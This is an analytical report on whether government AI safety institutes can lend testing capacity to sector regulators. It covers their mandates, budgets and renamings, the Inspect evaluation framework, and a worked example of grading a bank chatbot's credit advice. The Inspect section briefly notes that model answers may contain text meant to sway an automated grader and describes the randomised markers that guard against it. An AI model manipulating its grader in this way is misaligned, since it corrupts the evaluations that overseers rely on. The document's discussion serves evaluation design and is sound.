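# Government AI safety institutes as a source of technical help for sector regulators

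## What safety institutes and sector regulators do, and what sharing capacity means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK founded the first in 2023, and other governments followed over the next three years. Most of their testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of it checks for abilities that could cause grave harm, such as helping with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon. The institutes generally do not issue licences or fines. The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as technical organisations in its *Mission Statement* (2024).

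Each sector regulator has legal powers, which the institutes lack, over one field such as medicines, finance, communications or aviation. The products and firms they oversee now use AI, and judging it takes people who know how to test a large model. Those people are scarce, and industry pays them well. Governments already employ some of them at the institutes, so it would be cheaper for regulators to borrow their expertise than for each to build its own. Whether regulators can borrow it depends first on what the institutes are for and how large they are.

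### The institutes and their resources

| Country | Start | Host and legal standing | Money and staff | Official purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2023 | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, since 2026 | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | Understand the most serious risks of AI, chiefly in security and crime |
| US | Under President Biden | Part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department; a bill of 2026 would write it into law | $10m a year | Industry's contact point for testing; evaluations of national-security risks; voluntary standards |
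| Australia | June 2026 | Part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.4m over four years | Test models, support regulators, shape safe development |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore | Members of the international network from November 2024 | Government institutes or mandated offices | Singapore: about A$11m a year | Technical work to advance AI safety |

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, called it the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. Its staff were to test new types of AI so that government would know what each model could do, and to do basic research on keeping people safe as the technology advanced quickly. The paper also promised to make the institute's work available to the world. The institute answered to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology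 until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department. Under the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses a new taskforce in charge of AI strategy. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported a warning from the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurance that the institute would keep its momentum.

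The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The centre relies on voluntary access agreements, under which developers let it test their models though no law requires them to. The centre itself also rests on administrative decisions rather than statute. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill in June that would put the office into law and authorise its funding.

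Australia set up its institute late. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by the ministers Ayres and Charlton, announced the body in November 2025, and Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* gives 2 June 2026 as the date it began operating. By then Australia had belonged to the international network for a year and a half, because the network admits government offices as well as institutes. The second of the institute's three listed goals is to support regulators and agencies in responding to emerging risks and harms. The American centre's task list has no such goal. It includes coordinating with other federal agencies and names the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence community. Regulators of medicine, finance or communications could be covered only by the general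 reference to other agencies.

Safety institutes' budgets differ widely. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, although the United States has most of the leading developers. Australia's allocation works out at A$7.35 million a year, less than Singapore's in a comparison by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The same comparison includes OpenAI, which spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that an Australian senate committee heard the new institute would run on a fraction of its peers' funding,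 and that the institute's minister replied it would still have comparable features.

These sums limit how much help any regulator can expect. A hundred technical staff can test each new frontier model or answer requests from a dozen regulators, but they don't have time to do both. An institute with a tenth of the money has to turn down more work. Leadership turnover has added to the difficulty at the American centre, which hired and dismissed a director within days in April 2026. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

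### What the new names changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists and the national cyber security agency. Kyle (2025) gave the same security rationale ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee.

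People disagreed about how much had changed. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the worry that government was turning from safety towards national security. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. Both may be right about the institute's daily work, but the sentence on bias still matters to sector regulators. A financial regulator may need to know whether a lender's model turns down one group of applicants more often than another, and a medical regulator may need to know whether a diagnostic tool performs worse on darker skin. These are questions of bias, and the British institute has announced other priorities. Fraud, however, falls within both the institute's new remit and ordinary financial supervision.

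The American change, on 3 June 2025, had a different target and replaced "safety" in the institute's name with "standards" and "innovation". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre's task list emphasised voluntary standards, unclassified tests of national-security risks and comparisons of American systems with those of adversaries. The department also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That line doesn't bar the centre from helping a domestic regulator, but it suggests that a regulator who asked for help in tightening a rule would find a less willing partner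 than one who asked for help in measuring something.

The American centre's third name is weaker evidence of its priorities. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents. The centre was using its new name within weeks. Its published tasks are the same six as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

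A more consequential change concerns who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. In November ABC News reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which Congress began to question in August. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while defenders expect the arrangement to bring it more prominence and perhaps a larger budget. This change and the British transfer of the same summer bring two of the best-known institutes closer to heads of government, but no closer to sector regulators such as medicines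 agencies or bank supervisors.

The institutes' international network has also changed its name. It grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and started work in San Francisco on 21 November that year with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025, after a meeting alongside a large AI research conference in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the new name reflected the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology, and announced that the UK would coordinate the group. Members have since met in Seoul to continue work on common practice, according to the AI Security Institute's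 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

The word "safety" disappeared here too, but the result may suit sector regulators better than the national changes do. A sound method for checking whether a test gives the same result twice is useful in any field. Governments disagree about which risks deserve attention, so an aviation regulator has little use for another country's list of risks.

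### What a sector regulator decides

Regulators differ by country and field, but much of their work falls into four kinds of decision, each of which needs a different kind of technical evidence.

The best-known task of sector regulators is authorisation. Before a company may sell a medical device or a medicine, an authority must conclude that the product is safe enough and works for a stated use. The evidence must therefore cover the version the company intends to sell, used on the patients it is meant for. An average score is rarely enough, because the authority will also want to know what kinds of error occur, how often, in which patients, and what the maker will do when it updates the software.

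Supervision is the continuous oversight of a firm. A bank supervisor examining a lender that uses AI wants to know whether the lender keeps track of its models, who checked them, what happens when an outside supplier changes one overnight, and whether staff can carry on without it. Test results help, particularly when the tests are repeated over time, but much of the evidence comes from the firm's own records and interviews with its managers.

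After something goes wrong, the regulator investigates. It has to establish which version of the system was running, what the person typed, what the system produced and what the person did next. Technical staff may try to reproduce the failure and trace it to the underlying model, the product built on it or the way someone used it. The firm can usually contest the finding, so the work has to withstand challenge by an opposing expert.

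Guidance is more general because it applies to many products. A regulator that tells firms how to validate a chatbot or monitor an automated adviser needs to know which failures are common across many systems and which tests can detect them. Research on frontier models is easiest to apply to guidance, while licensing and enforcement decisions usually require evidence much more specific to the case.

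### Testing a model and testing a system

A hypothetical company sells clinics a triage tool that runs on another company's frontier model. Patients type in their symptoms, and the tool sorts each message as needing emergency care, a same-day appointment or a routine appointment. A nurse looks over the results.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system does, with a stated scoring method. The result can depend on that method. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 describe an emergency and 980 are routine. A tool that labels every message routine would score 98 per cent if the evaluator counts correct labels, but zero if the evaluator counts the share of emergencies caught. A regulator who saw only the first score would not know that the tool missed every emergency.

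A model-level test examines the AI model by itself. For example, the evaluator writes 500 descriptions of symptoms, has doctors agree on the right category for each, and sends the descriptions directly to the frontier model. An evaluation framework, which is software that runs the test cases, scores the answers and records the results, can automate most of the work. The evaluator can then run the same cases on a rival model the next day and compare the results.

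A system-level test examines the finished triage tool along with its safeguards, users and setting. It covers the company's instructions to the model, any filter on its answers, the screen the nurse sees, and the patients, who misspell words and leave out symptoms such as chest pain. The test should measure how many emergencies reach a doctor in time.

Either test can give a better result than the other. A model might miss 5 of 20 emergencies, but if an attentive nurse catches 4 of those 5, the clinic misses only one. Another model might catch all 20 in the laboratory but miss an emergency in use because a web form cuts off a long message before the worst symptom. Anyone who authorises the triage tool needs the second kind of test, but the institutes were founded mainly to do the first. The British founding paper and the Australian goals both allow for more, and the Australian body is to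 test applications as well as models.

### Four forms of shared capacity

Shared technical capacity means tools, testing, advice or staff that one body holds and several regulators can use in their own decisions. An institute may supply the evidence, but the regulator weighs it and is legally responsible for the outcome. Capacity can be shared even if each piece of work serves only one regulator, as when a team tests a triage tool for one regulator this month and a trading system for another the next.

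The first way an institute can help is by publishing a free tool, such as an evaluation framework or a set of test cases. The medical regulator in the example downloads it, adds its own descriptions of symptoms and runs the test. An extra user costs the institute almost nothing. But the regulator needs engineers who can run the software and doctors who can write the cases, and a regulator with neither gains little from the tool.

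A second possibility is that the institute runs the test on the regulator's behalf. The regulator names the product and the question, and the institute obtains access, designs the test, runs it and reports the results. This helps regulators that have no engineers of their own, and the institute can fit the test closely to a particular decision. But it takes up the institute's scarcest staff time, and it requires either the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

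The third form is advice and seconded staff. A specialist might read the triage company's application and point out that its test cases included no children, a defect that takes an hour to spot and needs no new experiment. A seconded specialist works inside the regulator for some months. This takes more of the institute's staff time than a meeting would, but the regulator's employees learn by working alongside the specialist and retain some of the skill after the secondment ends.

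Finally, a regulator may want to see existing results. If the institute tested the triage tool's underlying model before its release, the regulator could read about known weaknesses without paying for new tests. This is the cheapest form of help to supply, but it can be the hardest to arrange because a developer who opened a model voluntarily may have attached conditions. Confidential findings may also need an information gateway, a legal provision that allows one public body to pass such information to another.

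The forms work best in combination, and each has a different weakness. A regulator that uses a framework without advice can end up with a clear score on the wrong question. If advisers can't see test results, they have to guess about a model their colleagues have already tested.

### Four grades of evidence

Official documents speak freely of supporting, partnering and coordinating, and the words cover very different amounts of help. Four grades of evidence separate them.

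The lowest grade of evidence is a mandate saying that an institute should help regulators. Australia's second goal is an example, since it establishes what the government wants but not whether any regulator has asked for help. The second grade is an agreement between an institute and a named regulator. It shows that the two organisations have identified each other and perhaps settled who pays and who may see what, but it may go unused. The third is delivery of help, such as a test report, a training course or a seconded specialist. The fourth is a regulator's use of that help in a decision, for instance by citing the institute's test in an authorisation, changing a supervisory demand because of it or building it into guidance that firms must take into account.

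The grades are ordered by how much each kind of evidence proves, but an arrangement can reach a higher grade without meeting the lower ones. For example, an official can send useful advice to a colleague in another agency without a mandate or an agreement. The top grade doesn't measure quality, because a regulator can rely on a poor test. Much of the file behind a licence or supervisory decision stays confidential, so some use will leave no public trace. A search that finds no fourth-grade case therefore can't show that none occurred.

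Suppose a medical regulator downloads an institute's free evaluation framework without telling anyone and runs it on the triage tool. The two bodies have no agreement, and the institute may never learn of the download. This still counts as shared capacity, because one body holds the framework and any number of regulators can use it. The download is evidence of delivery, and if the result affects the authorisation, the case reaches the fourth grade. However, the regulator received only software. Its own staff decided which cases to run and what score would be good enough, and a university's framework might have served as well. A tool that is available online but has no known regulator users falls short of delivery, however many companies and researchers have adopted it.

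In the other case, an institute briefs a ministry every week and never speaks to a regulator. The British institute's joint work with the Home Office on criminal misuse shows how close this can come to regulatory help, because the subject is concrete, the partner is a public authority, and the findings may shape the law. But a ministry that drafts a bill or sets a strategy is not deciding whether to license a product or sanction a firm. The briefings become shared capacity, as the term is used here, only if the ministry passes their substance to a regulator that can use it in its own decisions. The exception is a ministry that has regulatory powers itself. Where a minister personally signs the licence for a drug or a device, the ministry is the sector regulator for that decision, and a briefing that informs it belongs in the fourth grade.

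## Published evaluation tools and guidance that regulators can use

Britain's AI Security Institute has gone furthest in publishing free tools. It released its evaluation framework, Inspect, in May 2024 and now develops it with an outside partner, Meridian Labs. In June 2026 the institute published more of the software behind its own evaluations. American bodies have concentrated on written guidance, while Japan and Singapore offer guidance and software together. Nearly all of this material is for people who build AI products or test them professionally, so a financial or medical regulator has to add a good deal before using any of it in a decision.

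### How Inspect works

An evaluator using Inspect writes a short Python program called a task. According to *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's online manual for the framework, a task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a table with one row for each test case. The input column holds the question or instruction for the model, and the target column holds either the right answer or guidance on how to judge the answer. The evaluator can add columns of background information, such as the kind of customer a case describes, and use them to break down the results. The table can be a spreadsheet saved in a plain format.

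The solver obtains an answer to each case. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply. Inspect has ready-made connections to more than 20 model providers. A more complex solver can hold a conversation over several turns and let the model run commands and search the web inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a mistake does no damage.

The scorer marks the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it only compares letters. Free text needs judgement, so Inspect can send the question, the answer and the target to a model, which grades the answer as correct or incorrect. New users may not realise that, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, the model under test grades its own work unless the evaluator names a different grader. The evaluator can also appoint a panel, in which case a verdict counts only if more than half of the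 graders return it. Because an answer might contain text meant to sway the grader, Inspect puts each answer between markers containing a random code. It generates the code after the model has replied, so the model can't forge the markers.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, and Inspect lets the evaluator run each case several times (the manual calls each run an epoch). The result can depend on how the evaluator combines the scores. If a model answers a case correctly in four runs out of five, then among the methods in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*, averaging gives 0.8, taking the most common result gives 1, and requiring all five runs to succeed gives 0. Averaging is the default, but a supervisor worried about occasional serious errors would have reason to require every run to succeed.

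The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* explains that Inspect logs the task, model, time and settings of every run, along with each input, output, target and score. If a reviewer corrects a score with the editing function, Inspect keeps the old value and can record the reviewer's name and reason. The logged settings can help explain why results differ. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in Inspect, averaged 0.55 over 16 runs of one benchmark and found that its result differed from others. It suspects the cause is differences in settings, such as the wording of the prompt, which people who run benchmarks often fail to report.

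For a regulator, the log may be the most useful part of the software, because a firm that contests a finding can see which grade each reply received. But the log is an ordinary file that anyone with a copy can alter with a few lines of code, so a regulator who expects a dispute should store the original securely. Restarting an interrupted test from its log also runs code that the log names. The institute advises users to do this only with logs they trust, so a regulator should be wary of restarting a test from a log sent in by a firm it supervises. Interpreting logs also takes skill, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that the field still has no standardised approach.

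### What the public collection contains

Inspect Evals is a public collection of ready-made tests for the Inspect framework. The British institute created it in 2024 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, and Arcadia Impact, an organisation that supports AI safety work. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented it as a way to advance safety research. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it.

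The catalogue in the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* has 222 entries. Of these, 129 are from Inspect Evals and the rest are from a second collection called Harbor. Coding accounts for 72 entries, about a third. Only 12 are tagged for medicine, law or finance, and 7 of those are in Inspect Evals.

Four of the seven have the medicine tag. HealthBench has 5,000 cases covering a wide range of healthcare situations, MedQA has 1,273 questions from medical board exams, and PubMedQA has 500 questions about abstracts of biomedical papers. The fourth tests knowledge about Uganda, including traditional medicine. The two with the law tag are AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies, and Pre-Flight, which has 300 questions on aviation rules and airport safety. The one with the finance tag is a set of 220 work tasks from 44 occupations. Harbor adds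 five more, including a 50-question test of financial research and a set of 1,000 tasks on Chinese law. A few relevant entries lack these tags, such as a radiology test with 451 questions about medical images.

Many of these tests measure what a model knows. An aviation regulator can use Pre-Flight to check whether a model can answer questions about flight dispatch, but not whether an airline's planning tool that uses the model is safe. Judging by their descriptions, none of the tests in the catalogue assesses whether credit advice is suitable. The closest is a Harbor test of 375 tasks that simulates customer service in four industries, including banking.

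How the maintainers choose tests helps to explain the gap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) lists their criteria, which include research citations, an origin in a major laboratory or academic group, difficulty for frontier models, and a preference for tasks over simple questions. These criteria are sensible for safety research, but a test of whether a chatbot mentions the cost of making only minimum card payments would do badly on all of them. It would be easy for frontier models, and few academics would cite it. A bank's supervisor would still want to know whether the bank's chatbot passes, because a chatbot with poor instructions might fail.

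A regulator should also check the quality of anything it borrows. Outside developers can now list their own tests in a register attached to the collection, and the UK AI Security Institute's *About the Register* describes the checks on these tests as fairly minimal. Even well-known tests can become unavailable. The institute's *Inspect Evals* records that a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems was taken offline because of a copyright notice.

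### A worked example: credit advice from a chatbot

Suppose a financial regulator wants to know whether a bank's customer-service chatbot gives unsuitable advice on credit. The regulator's specialists write 200 customer messages, 50 in each of four groups, and describe what a good and a bad reply to each would contain. The table gives one case from each group. All the cases and figures in this example are invented.

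| Group | Customer's message | Suitable reply | Unsuitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| In difficulty | Has missed two rent payments and asks for a higher card limit to cover the next | Points to free debt advice and doesn't encourage more borrowing | Recommends applying for the higher limit |
| Choosing a product | Has a steady wage and wants to borrow £3,000 over two years for a boiler | Compares the total cost of the bank's loan with that of its card | Recommends the card and leaves out the cheaper loan |
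| Minimum payments | Asks whether it is fine to pay only the minimum on a card each month | Explains that the debt will last longer and cost more | Reassures the customer without mentioning the cost |
| Routine | Asks how to change a payment date | Explains how | Suggests a new loan |

In Inspect, the customer's message becomes the input and the two descriptions of replies become the target. The group goes into a background column.

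The regulator then needs a scoring rule that a grader can apply to a single reply. Its lawyers and credit specialists might decide that a reply is unsuitable if it encourages borrowing that the customer plainly can't afford, recommends a product when the bank sells a clearly cheaper one for the same purpose, or omits a warning that the case marks as essential. Any one of these faults is enough, however helpful the rest of the reply is. The regulator counts refusals separately, because a chatbot that refused to answer anyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

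Inspect's standard solver tests only the model, because it sends messages through the model developer's interface. The regulator needs a system-level test, so an engineer has to write a connector between Inspect and a test copy of the chatbot, which the bank has to provide. Inspect sends each of the 200 messages five times, and a model from another company grades the 1,000 replies.

Before anyone relies on the grades, two credit specialists read a random sample of 200 replies and apply the same rule without seeing the grader's verdicts. They settle any disagreements between themselves. Their verdicts compare with the grader's as follows.

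| | Grader: unsuitable | Grader: suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: unsuitable | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Experts: suitable | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 182 replies, or 91 per cent. This sounds better than it is, because a grader that passed every reply would agree with them on 80 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

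κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts rate 20 per cent of the replies unsuitable and the grader flags 19 per cent, so they would agree by chance on 68.6 per cent of the replies (0.20 × 0.19 + 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.686). Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.686) ÷ (1 − 0.686), or about 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, publishes a tool that compares automated graders with human annotators in this way. Inspect includes a related measure for agreement among several judges.

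A regulator would probably care more about the 10 unsuitable replies that the grader passed, which were a quarter of all the unsuitable replies the experts found. The engineer could add examples of the missed replies to the grader's instructions and test it again. The experts would then have to read a fresh sample, since the new instructions would include replies from the old sample.

Suppose the regulator accepts the grader as it is, and the grader flags 190 of the 1,000 replies. The total of 19 per cent depends on how many cases of each kind the specialists wrote, and it doesn't estimate how many of the bank's customers receive bad advice. The breakdown is more informative:

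| Group | Flagged replies out of 250 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In difficulty | 95 | 38% |
| Choosing a product | 60 | 24% |
| Minimum payments | 33 | 13% |
| Routine | 2 | 1% |

The chatbot does worst with the customers whom bad advice would hurt most, which is a good reason to ask the bank what instructions it gave the chatbot about people in arrears. This result is a weaker basis for a penalty, because many of the grader's individual verdicts are wrong. Its two kinds of error almost cancelled out across the sample, where it flagged 38 replies and the experts flagged 40, so the overall rate is roughly right, but the errors may not cancel out within each group of customers. A person should read every reply that the regulator intends to put to the bank, and any reply for which the grader returned no readable verdict, because Inspect leaves such replies out of its averages.

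The regulator can also understate the margin of error. If it treats all 1,000 replies as independent, the 95 per cent interval around the total runs from about 17 to 22 per cent. But the five replies to each message may be nearly identical, in which case the regulator has only 200 separate observations and the interval runs from about 14 to 25 per cent. By default, Inspect avoids this mistake by averaging the replies to each message before it calculates the margin.

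If the bank disputes the result, it may want to repeat the grading. However, a grader on its usual settings can grade the same borderline reply differently from one run to the next. The random codes that guard against manipulation add to this variation because they make each grading request slightly different. An engineer can reduce the variation by fixing the grader's settings but can't always remove it, so the stored replies and the specialists' own readings are firmer evidence than the automated grades.

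The work divides between the software and the regulator like this:

| Part | Inspect supplies | The regulator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A way to load and organise the cases | The cases, and experts who know what suitable advice is |
| Solver | Connections to common models and a way to add others | A connector to the chatbot, and the bank's cooperation or a legal power |
| Scorer | Grading templates, panels and protection against manipulation | The scoring rule, the choice of grader and the human check |
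| Repeats and statistics | Repeated runs, averages, margins of error, results by group | The number of repeats and the level of failure it will tolerate |
| Log | A full record and a program for viewing it | Secure storage and staff to read it |

The regulator will find the equipment easier to provide than the staff. The package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends about 100 gigabytes of disk space for the ready-made collection and lists half a gigabyte of memory for most tests, although a few need 32. The regulator also needs a Python engineer, someone comfortable with statistics and several weeks of its credit specialists' time. The same page lists developers and researchers as the intended audience.

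### American measurement guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI. It groups their work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). Under "measure", organisations choose suitable measurements and keep track of them, but the framework prescribes no particular test or pass mark. In 2024 NIST added a *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content, and covers risks such as confident false statements and leaks of private data. A bank's risk manager can use both documents without writing any code. A supervisor could use them to prepare questions for a meeting with that manager, but they don't show how often the bank's chatbot gives bad advice.

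NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists among the agency's tasks a revision of the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A lending regulator's duties on discrimination come from legislation and don't depend on NIST's wording, but the regulator may find less to borrow from the new edition. The list also includes guidelines and resources to help federal agencies conduct their own evaluations of AI systems, which could be the most useful item for an American regulator. So far, the evidence for that item shows only a mandate, the lowest of the four grades.

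The AI 800 series deals more directly with advanced models. AI 800-1 advises developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on a second draft until March 2025. A regulator could use AI 800-1 to judge whether a developer's precautions are reasonable, but it has little bearing on a bank or hospital that buys the finished model.

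AI 800-2 is closer to the work in the credit example. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft in January 2026 and gave its main audience as technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including developers, companies that deploy AI and outside testers. The draft covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and suggests they may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, as many regulators are. NIST also asked for comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators. It didn't mention regulators, but they could use the draft as a checklist when a firm submits test results.

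Some responses to AI 800-2 came from groups with an interest in regulated fields. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which other civil rights organisations also signed, praised the effort to make evaluations valid and repeatable, and sought to expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents, which act over many steps and so have more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question.

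NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, applies generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. These statistical methods can separate an AI model's ability from the difficulty of the questions, and in many cases they quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST recommends the work to evaluators, developers and buyers of AI. A regulator would need a statistician to apply the methods, or to check a firm that claimed to have applied them.

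AI 200-2, a draft outside the series, may suit regulators better. NIST (2026) asked for comments on it in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building a customised assessment instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. The method covers older statistical models as well as chatbots and agents, which matters in medicine and lending, where much of the AI in use predates chatbots. But the organisation has to define its own objectives and design its own tests, and that work took the most expertise in the credit example.

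NIST has also begun its own programme to test models on data that developers haven't seen, so that models can't score well by memorising the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that the programme would start with large models that interpret images as well as text. Regulators can do the same at no cost by keeping their own test cases secret.

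NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document on automated evaluations from the institutes' international network, leaves out much of what a regulator needs. It does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), or the special problems of testing agents. An experienced laboratory can fill these gaps itself, but a regulator new to testing would need advice on building evaluations and interpreting results before it could make much use of the document.

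### Guides and software from Japan and Singapore

Japan's institute has published a guide to safety evaluation and another to red teaming, both for companies that develop AI systems or provide them to customers. The evaluation guide covers topics such as harmful output, false information, fairness, privacy and security, and gives the evaluator questions to consider under each. The red-teaming guide explains how to assemble a team, plan and carry out attacks, and report the findings. It calls for people who understand the field in which the company will use the system as well as people who know how to attack a model. The institute has also released an open-source evaluation tool. A regulator could adopt the evaluation guide's headings unchanged, but under fairness, for example, it would still have to decide which groups of customers to compare and how large a difference to accept.

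Singapore's Project Moonshot is more similar to Inspect. It is open-source software that combines benchmarks with red teaming, and it is intended for compliance staff as well as developers. Its graphical interface lets people who can't program run ready-made tests, but adding new cases or connecting an unusual product still takes technical skill.

The accompanying starter kit gives guidance on testing applications built on language models. It focuses on a few risks that many applications share, including false statements, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and weakness against hostile prompts. Of all these publications, it is the closest to the credit example because it tests the finished application. However, its general risks don't include unsuitable credit advice. A chatbot that recommended an expensive card to a customer in arrears could still pass the tests for the first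 three risks, because it could do so without saying anything false, offensive or confidential.

| Tool or guidance | Intended user | What it measures or covers | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Inspect Evals | Developers and researchers | Whatever the evaluator specifies; ready-made tests mostly of general abilities and safety | Python, statistics, subject expertise |
| NIST risk framework and generative AI profile | Organisations that build or use AI | How an organisation manages risk | Risk management |
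| AI 800-1 | Developers of foundation models | Precautions against misuse | Knowledge of model development and security |
| AI 800-2 | Technical evaluators | How to choose, run and report benchmarks | Experience of testing models |
| AI 800-3 | Evaluators, developers and buyers | Uncertainty in benchmark scores | Advanced statistics |
| AI 200-2 | Organisations designing their own tests | Whatever the organisation sets as its objective | Test design, subject expertise |
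| Japan's guides and tool | Developers and providers | Broad aspects of safety; resistance to attack | Testing, security, subject expertise |
| Project Moonshot | Developers and compliance staff | Benchmark results and resistance to attack | Little for ready-made tests; programming for new ones |
| Singapore's starter kit | Companies testing applications | Risks common to many applications | Knowledge of the application, some testing skill |

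### Who is known to use them

Apart from the British institute itself, the known users of Inspect are researchers. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, which dates from when Arcadia Impact managed the collection, lists among its aims ensuring that AI safety researchers have the evaluations they need. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its benchmarks in Inspect.

No sector regulator is known to have run Inspect, Project Moonshot or the Japanese tool for a decision, or to have relied on any of the AI 800 documents. These publications therefore don't count as help delivered to regulators, though some use may have left no public trace. Use of the NIST risk framework is especially hard to trace, since a regulator can borrow its headings for a questionnaire without running a test or naming the source.

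## Mandates and agreements that connect institutes to regulators

A regulator without the engineers to run a tool such as Inspect can ask an institute for help. Whether the institute helps depends largely on what its government has told it to do. Britain and the United States wrote their institutes' mandates mainly with other partners in mind. Australia made support for regulators one of its institute's three goals, and France built its institute partly out of a unit that already worked for regulators. None of the four countries is known to legally require its institute to help a regulator that asks.

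### Britain's separate help for regulators

In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, the UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" but would "appropriately share its findings" with regulators. It promised the same to policymakers, private companies, international partners and the public, so regulators had no priority. The word "appropriately" also let the institute decide what to share with each group.

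The rest of the paper was more tentative. The government said the institute's research would provide "technical tools for governance and regulation", and one of its examples was a method for checking whether an AI system complies with regulatory frameworks. Such a method would help a regulator more than almost anything else in the paper, but the government listed it among projects that the institute "may pursue". The government also said the institute "could" offer technical support to "relevant parts of the UK government". That phrase fits the medicines regulator, an agency of the health department, better than it fits the Financial Conduct Authority or the communications regulator Ofcom, which are independent of ministers.

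Three months later the government gave the job of supporting regulators to a separate central team in the technology department. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) lists the team's tasks as monitoring risks, coordinating regulators and looking for gaps in their powers. Government policy was that existing regulators should apply five principles to AI in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. The principles had no statutory force, and the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the aim was for regulators to apply them quickly and consistently. The technology department no longer exists, so a regulator with an old contact there may have to find out who does the job now.

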